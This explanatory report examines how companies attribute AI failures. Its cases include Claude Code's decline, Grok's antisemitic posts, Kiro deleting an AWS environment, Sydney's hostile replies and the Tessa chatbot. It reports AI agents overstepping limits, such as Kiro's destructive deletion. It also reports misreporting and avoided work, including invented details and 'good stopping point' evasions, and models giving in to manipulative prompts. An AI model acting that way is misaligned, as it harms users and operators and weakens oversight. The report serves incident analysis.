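Vanik's baseline is also weak. Claude had deleted his January logs, so the good period covers only two weeks. Judging from the figures, Claude made roughly 1,200 edits in those two weeks, compared with more than 14,000 in the next three. The ratio was already falling before the new model arrived, from 21.8 in the last few days of January to 6.3 in the following week. Either something else had gone wrong by then or the ratio depends heavily on the kind of work.

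Vanik's work did change. He ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in early March, across 10 projects. His requests rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March. The analysis treats some of that increase as deliberate, but it doesn't compare similar tasks before and after the decline.

Some of its other evidence is weaker than it looks. Vanik's script for catching Claude avoiding work, which searched for phrases such as "good stopping point", caught 173 instances after 8 March and none before. But he wrote it because of incidents like these, so it may not have been running earlier. The analysis also identifies 5 p.m. as the worst hour for reasoning, at 423 characters, but its table shows a lower figure, 373, for 7 p.m.

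Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. The company admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). It has denied deliberately making its models worse. Vanik's logs don't clearly support the suspicion. After 8 March, the typical block of reasoning was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them. The analysis still concluded that the amount of reasoning depended on load, because the amount varied more from hour to hour than before, but some hours had very few samples.

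The logs do support Cherny's claim that hiding the reasoning didn't reduce it. Estimated reasoning was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when Claude Code still showed it, and about 600 after it was completely hidden. This comparison assumes that hiding the text didn't change how Anthropic made the signatures. But hidden text can't explain the February decline, since all the reasoning was still visible then, and the count of files read doesn't depend on seeing any reasoning.

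### Five transcripts

Cherny changed part of his diagnosis within hours. He had asked users to send reports through the product, and one posted the identifiers of five sessions. After reading the transcripts, Cherny replied that these sessions had already been using high effort, so the lower default wasn't to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented several details, including a version number and a list of software packages, but it was correct on turns where it had reasoned at length. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, said he was looking into it with the model team, and suggested turning it off in the meantime.

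This is better evidence than a comparison between February and March, because the good and bad turns came from the same user's sessions. It still doesn't prove that the missing reasoning caused the errors, since something about those requests could have led Claude both to skip the reasoning and to guess. Cherny's team could have tested this by rerunning the same turns with a fixed amount of reasoning.

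Users tried a rough version of this by turning adaptive thinking off. One said it made a huge difference. The user who had sent the five sessions still got poor answers and decided that adaptive thinking wasn't the explanation.

Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The model team may have ruled it out as a cause, or the company may have treated it as a separate matter. Anthropic said it immediately confirmed that its API, the service businesses use to call the models directly, was unaffected, but it didn't explain how it had checked.

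Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and blamed the harness, not the models. The postmortem is good evidence that the problems were real. Blaming the harness is probably right for the three named changes, but it is too strong a conclusion for all the complaints, because the February decline began around the launch of a new model.

Vanik and Laurenzo were right that something had gone wrong, and probably right that reasoning was involved, since two of the three changes reduced or deleted it. They had much less evidence for blaming the hidden display. Cherny correctly rejected that explanation and identified the effort setting, which Anthropic later called a mistake. But closing the complaint was premature, because the bug that deleted old reasoning was still active when he replied in early April, and he evidently didn't know about it.

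Some users' claims remain unresolved. InfoQ mentions complaints on Reddit that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expected. Another Reddit user said that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. Nolan reported that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and how often it completed tasks, but her article doesn't explain how the firm combined these into a single figure. She also cited tests by another company, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, a difference too small to be evidence of a decline.

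### What gets in the investigators' way

In the Claude Code dispute, Vanik had his conversations but not the reasoning behind Claude's later replies. Anthropic could check how much reasoning Claude had done, but its staff needed a user's report to read the conversation. Cherny told users that a report lets staff see the conversation and nothing else from the user's code. He could compare the turns that had reasoning with those that didn't only after somebody sent such reports.

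Anthropic had run into the same limit during its 2025 infrastructure bugs, when its privacy rules kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed. The rules protect users, who put medical questions, passwords and trade secrets into chatbots. A company can partly work around this limit by grouping reports by technical details, such as version, hardware and effort setting, as OpenAI did with its retention figures. This can reveal a faulty server, but it probably can't show that a user worded a request badly.

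Reported conversations also can't show whether a pattern is specific to bad turns, because people rarely report good ones. If nine out of ten bad turns had no reasoning, the engineer might blame the lack of it, even if nine out of ten good turns had none either. To check, the engineer would need a sample of ordinary conversations, which the privacy rules restrict.

Staff may also be using different software from everyone else. At Anthropic, an experiment with message queues was running only inside the company, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid a bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. It had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and it took over a week to find and confirm. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. OpenAI had required something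 similar of its employees six months earlier.

Standard tests often miss these faults. Anthropic tried out an instruction to give shorter replies for several weeks and saw no decline in the tests it ran. Broader tests it ran later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many test questions. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a new line in the prompt reduces this to 77%. With fresh questions for each version, a company would need about 2,900 per version to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Giving both versions the same questions would reduce this number. But if every test started in a new session, no number of questions would reveal the bug with idle sessions.

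Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also plans to add a waiting period and a gradual release. This should make it easier to connect complaints to a cause, because fewer changes will reach all users at once. In March and April, each of the three changes affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

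### Studies of people who handle failures

Researchers studied this problem before ChatGPT existed. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that one good bug report can be enough to find a fault in ordinary software, because it can include the steps to reproduce it and a record of the code that failed. A report about an AI model usually has neither, so developers need many similar reports to tell a pattern from a one-off error.

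Deblinder, a research tool, places similar reports near each other on a map. Ten AI practitioners tried it on reports about a model that detects whether people in photographs are wearing glasses. The model was over 99% accurate, but the participants still found consistent kinds of failure. They could test their guesses by finding similar photographs or editing one to see if the model's answer changed. Retraining the model with more examples of those failures improved it. But Deblinder was designed to find a model's weak points, so it wasn't particularly helpful for telling a fault in the model from a fault in the software that runs it.

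More recent work suggests that people can agree on causes when they have enough information. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users had reported while running or adapting three families of open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. It attributed 45.7% of them to the computing environment, such as incompatible software, and 25.4% to the user's own settings. Two people labelled each case independently and agreed almost perfectly, scoring above 0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

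The symptoms also helped identify the causes. Crashes, which made up 61.1% of the failures, mostly pointed to the computing environment, while wrong output was a typical sign of faults in how the software split text into tokens. But Yu and colleagues could use logs, screenshots and discussions with the developers, and they kept only cases with a definite failure. They dropped 475 of 1,180 candidates at the last stage of selection, and these may well have included the reports that a triage team finds hardest. The users were also running the models themselves, so these percentages can't serve as base rates for a company's chatbot.

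Businesses that build products on someone else's model find the causes much harder to separate. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education, most of whom used models through an API. Many could collect evidence that their product was failing but couldn't use it to improve the product. They didn't know whether the fault lay in their prompt, in the system that looked up documents for the model, or in the model itself. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this problem is, but it is unsurprising among people who can't test the weights or the servers.

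Large companies have similar difficulties. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. The teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating their products. Some said basic health checks were their only effective method for models whose output varies.

AI can take over some of the searching. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a trial at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment, in which AI agents wrote reports on why the company's nightly software tests had failed. Engineers valued the reports mainly for finding the relevant parts of the logs, even when they rejected the agent's explanation. They found its confidence scores hard to interpret, and a plausible but wrong explanation could mislead them.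 A team of agents did no better than a single agent, took about three times as long, and cost twice as much.

Vanik's analysis was similarly useful because Claude's counts of files read and edited gave Anthropic something specific to check, even though its explanation was doubtful.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could have caught the bug that deleted old reasoning. It gave them the faulty code changes to review, along with other code for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is promising, but by then Anthropic's engineers knew which changes to give the models. A real investigation would have meant checking many harmless changes too, and the company didn't say how often Opus 4.7 would have flagged those by mistake.

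## When one output has more than one cause

Suppose the engineer with the cover-letter report finds a stored note from March in which the user wrote "be brutal with me". When the engineer deletes the note, the insult stops. The engineer puts the note back and removes "be blunt" from the system prompt, and the insult stops again. With both the note and the full prompt in place, another company's model gives a harsh but civil reply. The first test seems to show that the note caused the insult, the second that the system prompt did, and the third that the model did.

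The tests were right. The insult needed the note, the instruction, and model weights that produce abuse when given both, so changing any one of them prevented it. The earlier base-rate calculations treated the user, the deployment and the model as competing causes whose shares add up to 100%. That works well enough for deciding what to check first, but it can't describe a case that needed several causes at once, as some of the worst public incidents seem to have done.

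### Grok in July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI updated Grok's public system prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* quotes a line that told the chatbot it could be politically incorrect if it had good evidence for what it said. On 8 July, Grok posted a wave of antisemitic replies on X.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how the incident began with a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok drew attention to the surname and used the phrase "every damn time", a reference to an antisemitic meme. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied with many stereotypes about Jews, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Far-right users soon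 noticed, and under a post by one of them, someone asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated". Two days later xAI apologised and gave what sounded like a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update to code upstream of Grok had accidentally restored a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours. In the apology, reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the update "independent of the underlying language model".

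The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third instructed it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had shown in a thread, including hate speech. So the old instructions made Grok easier to manipulate, which was roughly Musk's complaint.

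Users supplied hostile threads and at least one very leading question, but Grok brought up the surname before anyone asked about it, and The Decoder noted that some antisemitic comments appeared without clear prompting. The three lines of instructions allowed Grok to offend people and told it to copy the tone of the thread. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, though, and a chatbot could have followed them by just being rude to the troll.

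The rest must have come from the posts Grok was reading, from its weights, or from both. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok's training data included X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories. CBS News reported that when users pointed out that Grok had misidentified "Steinberg", it admitted the error and then went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. This also suggests that the model contributed, because an instruction to copy users' tone doesn't explain it very well, although other posts in those threads may have been hostile.

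### How to divide the blame

xAI's phrase about the language model could mean two things. If it meant that nobody had changed the weights on 7 July, when the update went live, it was probably right, and this would explain why the trouble started when it did. If it meant that the weights had played no part, its ablations couldn't have shown that. They varied the instructions, and as far as the public account goes, every run used the same model.

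The useful comparison is to run the same model with and without the old instructions, in both friendly and hostile threads. The rates below are invented because xAI published none.

| Share of replies that are hateful | Ordinary thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Without the old instructions | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| With the old instructions | 0.1% | 20% |

Removing the instructions would cut the worst rate from 20% to 0.5%, preventing 97.5% of the hateful replies in hostile threads. Moving the conversation to an ordinary thread would cut it from 20% to 0.1%, preventing 99.5%. These percentages add up to 197% because most of the replies needed both causes, so either fix would have stopped them. There is therefore no clear way to say what share of the replies was the users' fault.

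The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the increase between the causes. It adds the causes in every order and averages what each one adds. The instructions add 0.09 points if they come first and 19.5 if they come second, or 9.8 on average. The hostile thread adds 10.2 on average, and together they account for the whole increase. This is a reasonable way to split a bill, but xAI would have learned more from the four numbers in the table.

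To measure how much Grok's weights contributed, xAI would have to test other models with the worst combination of instructions. If most of them also produced hateful replies about 20% of the time, the instructions would have caused such replies in almost any chatbot. If the others did so 0.1% of the time, something in Grok's weights made it unusually responsive to those instructions.

The nearest public evidence came six months later. The OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) summarises a test by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. Grok did worst of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content. The test did vary the model, but xAI had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the day after the July posts, so the result is weak evidence about the weights that were running on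 8 July.

Outsiders usually can't do much better. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a regulator without internal access who can show that a system behaves harmfully but can't tell whether the model or its input is at fault. But xAI published the three lines, so anyone who could call the same model directly could have tried part of the comparison.

### The replies about South Africa

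Grok had malfunctioned in a simpler way two months earlier. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

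These users contributed almost nothing to the replies, since a question about baseball doesn't call for an answer about South Africa. The instruction also specified the subject, whereas the July lines only set a tone. In a table like the one above, the bottom row would have a high rate whatever the thread was about. The single label "prompt change" fits the May replies fairly well, although a better model might have kept South Africa out of conversations about baseball.

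Even here, a second cause is worth recording. xAI said the change had circumvented its code review and promised checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. Less than eight weeks later, an update put unwanted instructions into Grok's prompt again. Both incidents suggest that xAI had weak control over what went into the prompt, although the company called the first an unauthorised modification and the second an upstream code change. US lawmakers seem to have made the connection. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which checks the company had introduced after May, and whether testing before the July update had shown any signs of antisemitism.

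The July posts also helped cause later ones. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for it, the model searched the internet and picked up the viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The users' question was harmless and the search tool worked. xAI adjusted the prompt.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to a tool that shows customers their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers hadn't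 needed a second person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It said any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem.

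Both accounts can be true. The permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so from among many possible actions. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had repaired the environment in place. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but it also matters how often a person would make it.

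Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison to make, but the company gave no figures. It could give Kiro the same task and permissions 100 times in a copy of the environment, count the deletions, and have some experienced engineers attempt the same task. If Kiro deleted the environment about as often as they did, "coincidence" would be a fair word. If Kiro deleted it in 40 runs and none of the engineers did, Kiro would have a problem, and restricting its permissions would limit the damage without fixing that problem.

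The test would also need to reproduce the information Kiro had. Deleting and recreating an environment is often sensible when nobody is using it, and Kiro may not have been able to tell that customers were using this one. Neither account covers whether Kiro asked for authorisation before the deletion. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, the engineer would bear much more of the responsibility.

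When an incident is labeled only as a permissions problem, the fixes tend to be about permissions. Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, which may well prevent a repeat inside the company. But Amazon also sells Kiro to other businesses and doesn't control the permissions they give it, so those customers still have the problem if Kiro is too quick to delete things.

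Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that one was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. At least four things went wrong: the page was old, the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, the engineer trusted the tool, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

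Amazon's internal note seems to have been closer to this. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that the note listed new uses of generative AI that didn't yet have established safeguards under "contributing factors". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relayed the newspaper's finding that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" disappeared from the document before the meeting. In a scathing response, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026), a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, argued that a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool had contributed and say what it was changing.

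### Whether giving in to a user is a fault

Microsoft blamed crafted prompts for Copilot's threats, and Musk blamed adversarial prompts for Grok's praise of him. But a model that gives in to manipulation has arguably still failed. If a company's rules forbid its chatbot to praise Hitler, the chatbot breaks them by doing so, no matter who asks. Musk himself described a fault in Grok when he called it too compliant and too eager to please.

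The companies' defenders can reply that no system withstands every determined user. Google's bounty staff thought there might be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model. If every successful jailbreak counts as a model failure, then every model has failed, and engineers can't use that label to choose which reports to work on.

How much effort the user needs affects both arguments. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against one chatbot and one in 10,000 against another. Someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of success with the first and a 0.2% chance with the second. Someone who automates 50,000 attempts will almost certainly defeat both. The reply is therefore correct about the most determined users, but it doesn't excuse the first chatbot, which casual users could defeat in an afternoon. In July 2025, Grok recommended Hitler in response to a single leading question.

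A weakness of this kind can come from a model's instructions rather than its weights. xAI's ablations suggest that three lines of old instructions made Grok much more suggestible. A company that assumed the model itself was the cause might have spent weeks retraining it instead of deleting the lines. Also, some provoked outputs aren't failures. If the cover-letter user had asked the chatbot to play a cruel hiring manager and got a mock insult, the chatbot would have followed the request without breaking a rule.

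OpenAI deals with this by keeping its Usage Policies, which cover what people may do with its products, separate from the Model Spec. Sheahan applied both to the possible gift-card scam, in which ChatGPT polished the user's message after warning against asking for money. If the user used the message to mislead someone, OpenAI would treat that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and might act against the account. The model had probably not broken its own rules, but Sheahan added that this depended on whether the user had said they intended a scam.

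Because the rulebooks are separate, a user's bad behaviour doesn't automatically clear the model. One user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT helped with increasingly aggressive tactics. OpenAI counted this against the model, which isn't supposed to encourage negativity towards individuals. Another user was trying to get prompts past a content filter, and ChatGPT guaranteed that its suggestions would work, but they didn't. OpenAI faulted the model for overstating what it knew. OpenAI also recorded a minor violation for the destructive spreadsheet macro, because ChatGPT should have asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

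### Writing down more than one cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes recording three kinds of causes. System factors are fixed features such as training data, the system prompt and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as the user's request and the available tools. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though Ezell and colleagues say the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. Excessive access to tools and poor decisions are separate entries, so an investigator can record both for Kiro.

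| Possible cause of the AWS interruption | What would confirm it | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's role had too much access | The role's settings on that day | Narrower permissions |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | The approval records | Peer review |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Its logs and reasoning, and repeated runs on a copy | Training or instructions that favour reversible steps |

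Amazon's published safeguards address the first two rows. The third would stay open until somebody checked it, even if the check showed that Kiro had made a reasonable choice.

Recording only one cause per incident can also distort a company's statistics. Suppose that out of 70 incidents, 20 involved only loose permissions, 10 involved only a bad decision by an agent, and 40 involved both. If staff record loose permissions as the cause whenever they find them, the tally will be 60 for permissions and 10 for bad decisions, even though bad decisions contributed to 50. A manager comparing the cost of the two fixes needs to know that tighter permissions would have prevented 60 incidents and better decisions 50.

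Researchers lose information in the same way when they record only one cause per incident. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted incidents into four categories and classified those with several contributing factors by whichever factor appeared first in the incident summary. The category could therefore depend on the order in which an engineer happened to mention the factors.

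Some automated systems have a better reason to use the first fault, which is that it helps them send a case to the people who can fix it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan investigates failures by its customer-service agent. Where possible, the system replays a failed conversation while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. It labels a case "multi-cause or unknown" if it can't isolate one cause. But when it prepares examples for retraining, it looks for the earliest defect. If that was in a tool, the case goes to the people who repair tools, even if the model made mistakes later.

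Meituan does this because the later mistakes followed from bad information, and training on them could teach the model to work around a broken tool. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) similarly instructs an AI judge that a fault outside the model still counts as an outside fault "even if the agent also stumbled". The rule protects the training data well, but it would be a poor way to close an incident report. Under it, the July posts would count as a code problem and Kiro's deletion as a permissions problem, and nobody would need to look at either model.

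A company that lists many causes can hide an awkward one among the harmless ones. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) borrows a partial remedy from hospitals, where doctors meet regularly to review cases that went badly. It rejects the "false choice" between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician, and asks reviewers to trace where the risk entered and assign a corrective action at each level. A cause is harder to ignore when it has a named fix and a person responsible for it.

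Most reports don't justify the time all this takes. For the cover-letter insult, the engineer could delete "be blunt" from the system prompt that afternoon and reasonably leave the user's note alone, since the user is entitled to ask for harsh feedback. Fixing the weights would need a separate ticket, because other users will have asked for brutal honesty too, and some may be using products whose system prompts the engineer can't edit.

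## Whether blaming users by default hides misalignment

When a company closes a report, it adds to the record its engineers will use to judge the next one. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports of insults like the one in the cover letter, and the model is at fault in 50. Staff have time to investigate 100, chosen at random, and find five model failures. They file the other 900 as user manipulation without investigating them. The records now show model failures in 0.5% of reports, when the true rate is 5%.

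The staff judged every case they investigated correctly, but they recorded 45 of the 50 model failures as pranks. The next engineer who looks up how often the model is to blame will find a rate of 0.5%, below the 1.5% needed to justify a $3,000 investigation of the cover-letter report. The engineer will close that report too, which makes the record look like slightly stronger evidence that users are to blame.

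The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of reports that staff investigate and the share of faults that an investigation finds. If managers respond to the 0.5% rate by cutting investigations from 100 to 20, staff will find about one failure in the next 1,000 reports, and the recorded rate will fall to 0.1%. Even if a new model doubled the true rate to 10%, the recorded rate would be only 0.2%, which would look like an improvement on the first year.

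The company could avoid this by marking the 900 reports "not investigated" and dividing the five failures by 100. That gives the correct rate of 5%, though a sample with so few failures could plausibly come from a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. This method only works because staff chose the 100 reports at random. Real teams tend to investigate whatever looks most serious. If their 100 reports included 20 of the failures, dividing by 100 would give 20% and dividing by 1,000 would give 2%, both wrong.

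An easier safeguard is to reopen some closed reports. In the first example, a random sample of 60 of the 900 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one model failure. This would be especially useful before a company trained software to sort its reports, because software trained on the old records would copy the staff's mistakes.

No company has published records that would show how often blaming users by default hides misalignment. Outsiders can only look at individual complaints that a company missed or rejected and that later turned out to be right.

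### Sydney before the launch

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about Sydney, a chatbot in the company's search engine, Bing. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes replies in which the chatbot told the user that it did "not learn or change from your feedback" and was "perfect and superior".

The user, Deepa Gupta, wrote that Sydney "became rude" after being compared with a robot called Sofia (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). When Gupta brought up reporting it, Sydney replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid".

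The reply from Microsoft's side was not much help. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes the customer service representative: "I’m not quite sure I understand your post. Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user on the forum wrote that the bot should be removed or fixed completely. *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (Marcus) also cites a 5 December post describing similar behaviour.

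Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of users in early February 2023, more than two months after Gupta's post. Within days, people were sharing similar hostile replies. In the best-known exchange, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him, and that he wasn't happily married.

An engineer reading Gupta's post in November would have had some reason to suspect the user. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta became more aggressive, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it, and Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic. But someone faking them in November would have had to guess how an unreleased product would behave in February. The swearing may have made things worse, but comparing a chatbot to a robot is a mild provocation.

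Microsoft's first explanations after the launch were mixed. The company reported a 77% approval rate in a review of the first week and said that Bing could be "prompted/provoked" into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. That wording includes innocent questions as well as attacks. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, then wrote that very long chats could confuse the model, and the company limited conversations to five turns.

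Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a member of the public had already found the problem and posted it on Microsoft's own website.

### "No one complaining"

Microsoft's claim to have heard no such complaints comes from Mikhail Parakhin, its chief executive for advertising and web services. On 19 February 2023 he tweeted that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining", with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to a copy of the tweets that a commenter posted in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, he added that the markets were mostly India and Indonesia, and that his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues.

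Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's post the next day. Matsakis reports that Parakhin later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. Parakhin seems to have believed what he wrote, since the posts that contradicted him were on a public Microsoft page.

Even a true count of zero would have been weaker evidence than it sounded, because the year of testing covered more than one model, and results from one model can't show much about its replacement. Parakhin tweeted that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, a Microsoft model, and that the version released in February used the best model OpenAI had produced. A Microsoft spokesperson also said that the feature tested in India from late 2020 was "based on earlier models", according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”*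 (2023).

Other people at Microsoft may have known about the complaints. A Bloomberg article in The Star reported that the company had spent months tuning its chatbot to fix disturbing responses. It said the responses dated back to November and that users had posted them on Microsoft's forum. If so, one part of Microsoft was working on a problem that the executive in charge thought nobody had raised. But the article quotes Microsoft only on general "insights" from testing, so it doesn't prove that anyone there had read Gupta's post.

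OpenAI may have known as well. In a 2024 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had started testing a version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board the two companies shared. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. By his account, the board then learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

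Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this and said that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Two years later, Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* said that Microsoft had confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, after an investigation by The New Yorker in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes the investigation on how OpenAI reacted. An employee asked a board member, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman hadn't mentioned in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, said it was "kind of completely ignored".

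If Gupta was talking to an early GPT-4, the post described a model closely related to the one Microsoft launched in February, so the complaint was a much better warning than one about an older system would have been. But the confirmation doesn't show which model answered Gupta, and Microsoft may have been running several versions that autumn.

Gupta's complaint about Sydney's replies went to somebody who didn't understand it, and it never reached the people counting complaints. Nobody at Microsoft is known to have blamed Gupta for the replies, but the effect on the count was the same as if the complaint had been dismissed. Parakhin's team counted no such complaints and treated that as evidence that the chatbot was fine.

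Microsoft did blame users a year later, when it attributed Copilot's threats to crafted prompts. Davalos and Bass noticed that those replies somewhat resembled Sydney's. The LessWrong commenter suggested that later models may pick up Sydney's character because they learn from web pages that include many of its conversations. Nobody has shown that this happened with Copilot, but a company that had already put the replies down to an attack would have little reason to test for it.

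### Tessa and the "flat out lie"

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, rejected a complaint much more openly in May 2023. Its website offered a chatbot, Tessa, meant to help prevent eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes what happened when Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried it.

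Maxwell asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its answer included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more details, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is ordinary diet advice, but Maxwell explained that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder.

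NEDA and Cass, the company that ran Tessa, went through three explanations in less than two weeks.

| Explanation | What NEDA or Cass said | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated report | A NEDA vice president called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie" | Maxwell sent screenshots, and the vice president deleted the comment |
| User manipulation | Traffic had surged by 600%, and "bad actors" had tried to trick Tessa | Maxwell had asked plain questions |
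| A change to the software | Cass had added a feature that let Tessa write new answers | Both organisations accept this, but disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to it |

The vice president was Sarah Chase, who ran NEDA's communications. According to a Gizmodo article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, she briefly apologised after seeing the screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, also got the same kind of advice from Tessa. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

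Chase had a reason to think the complaint was false. The researchers who designed Tessa had given it only prewritten answers so that "it couldn’t go off the rails", as Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, put it. If Tessa could only repeat approved text, a person who claimed it had given them diet tips had to be making that up. The mistake was to rely on the intended design without checking Tessa's actual replies.

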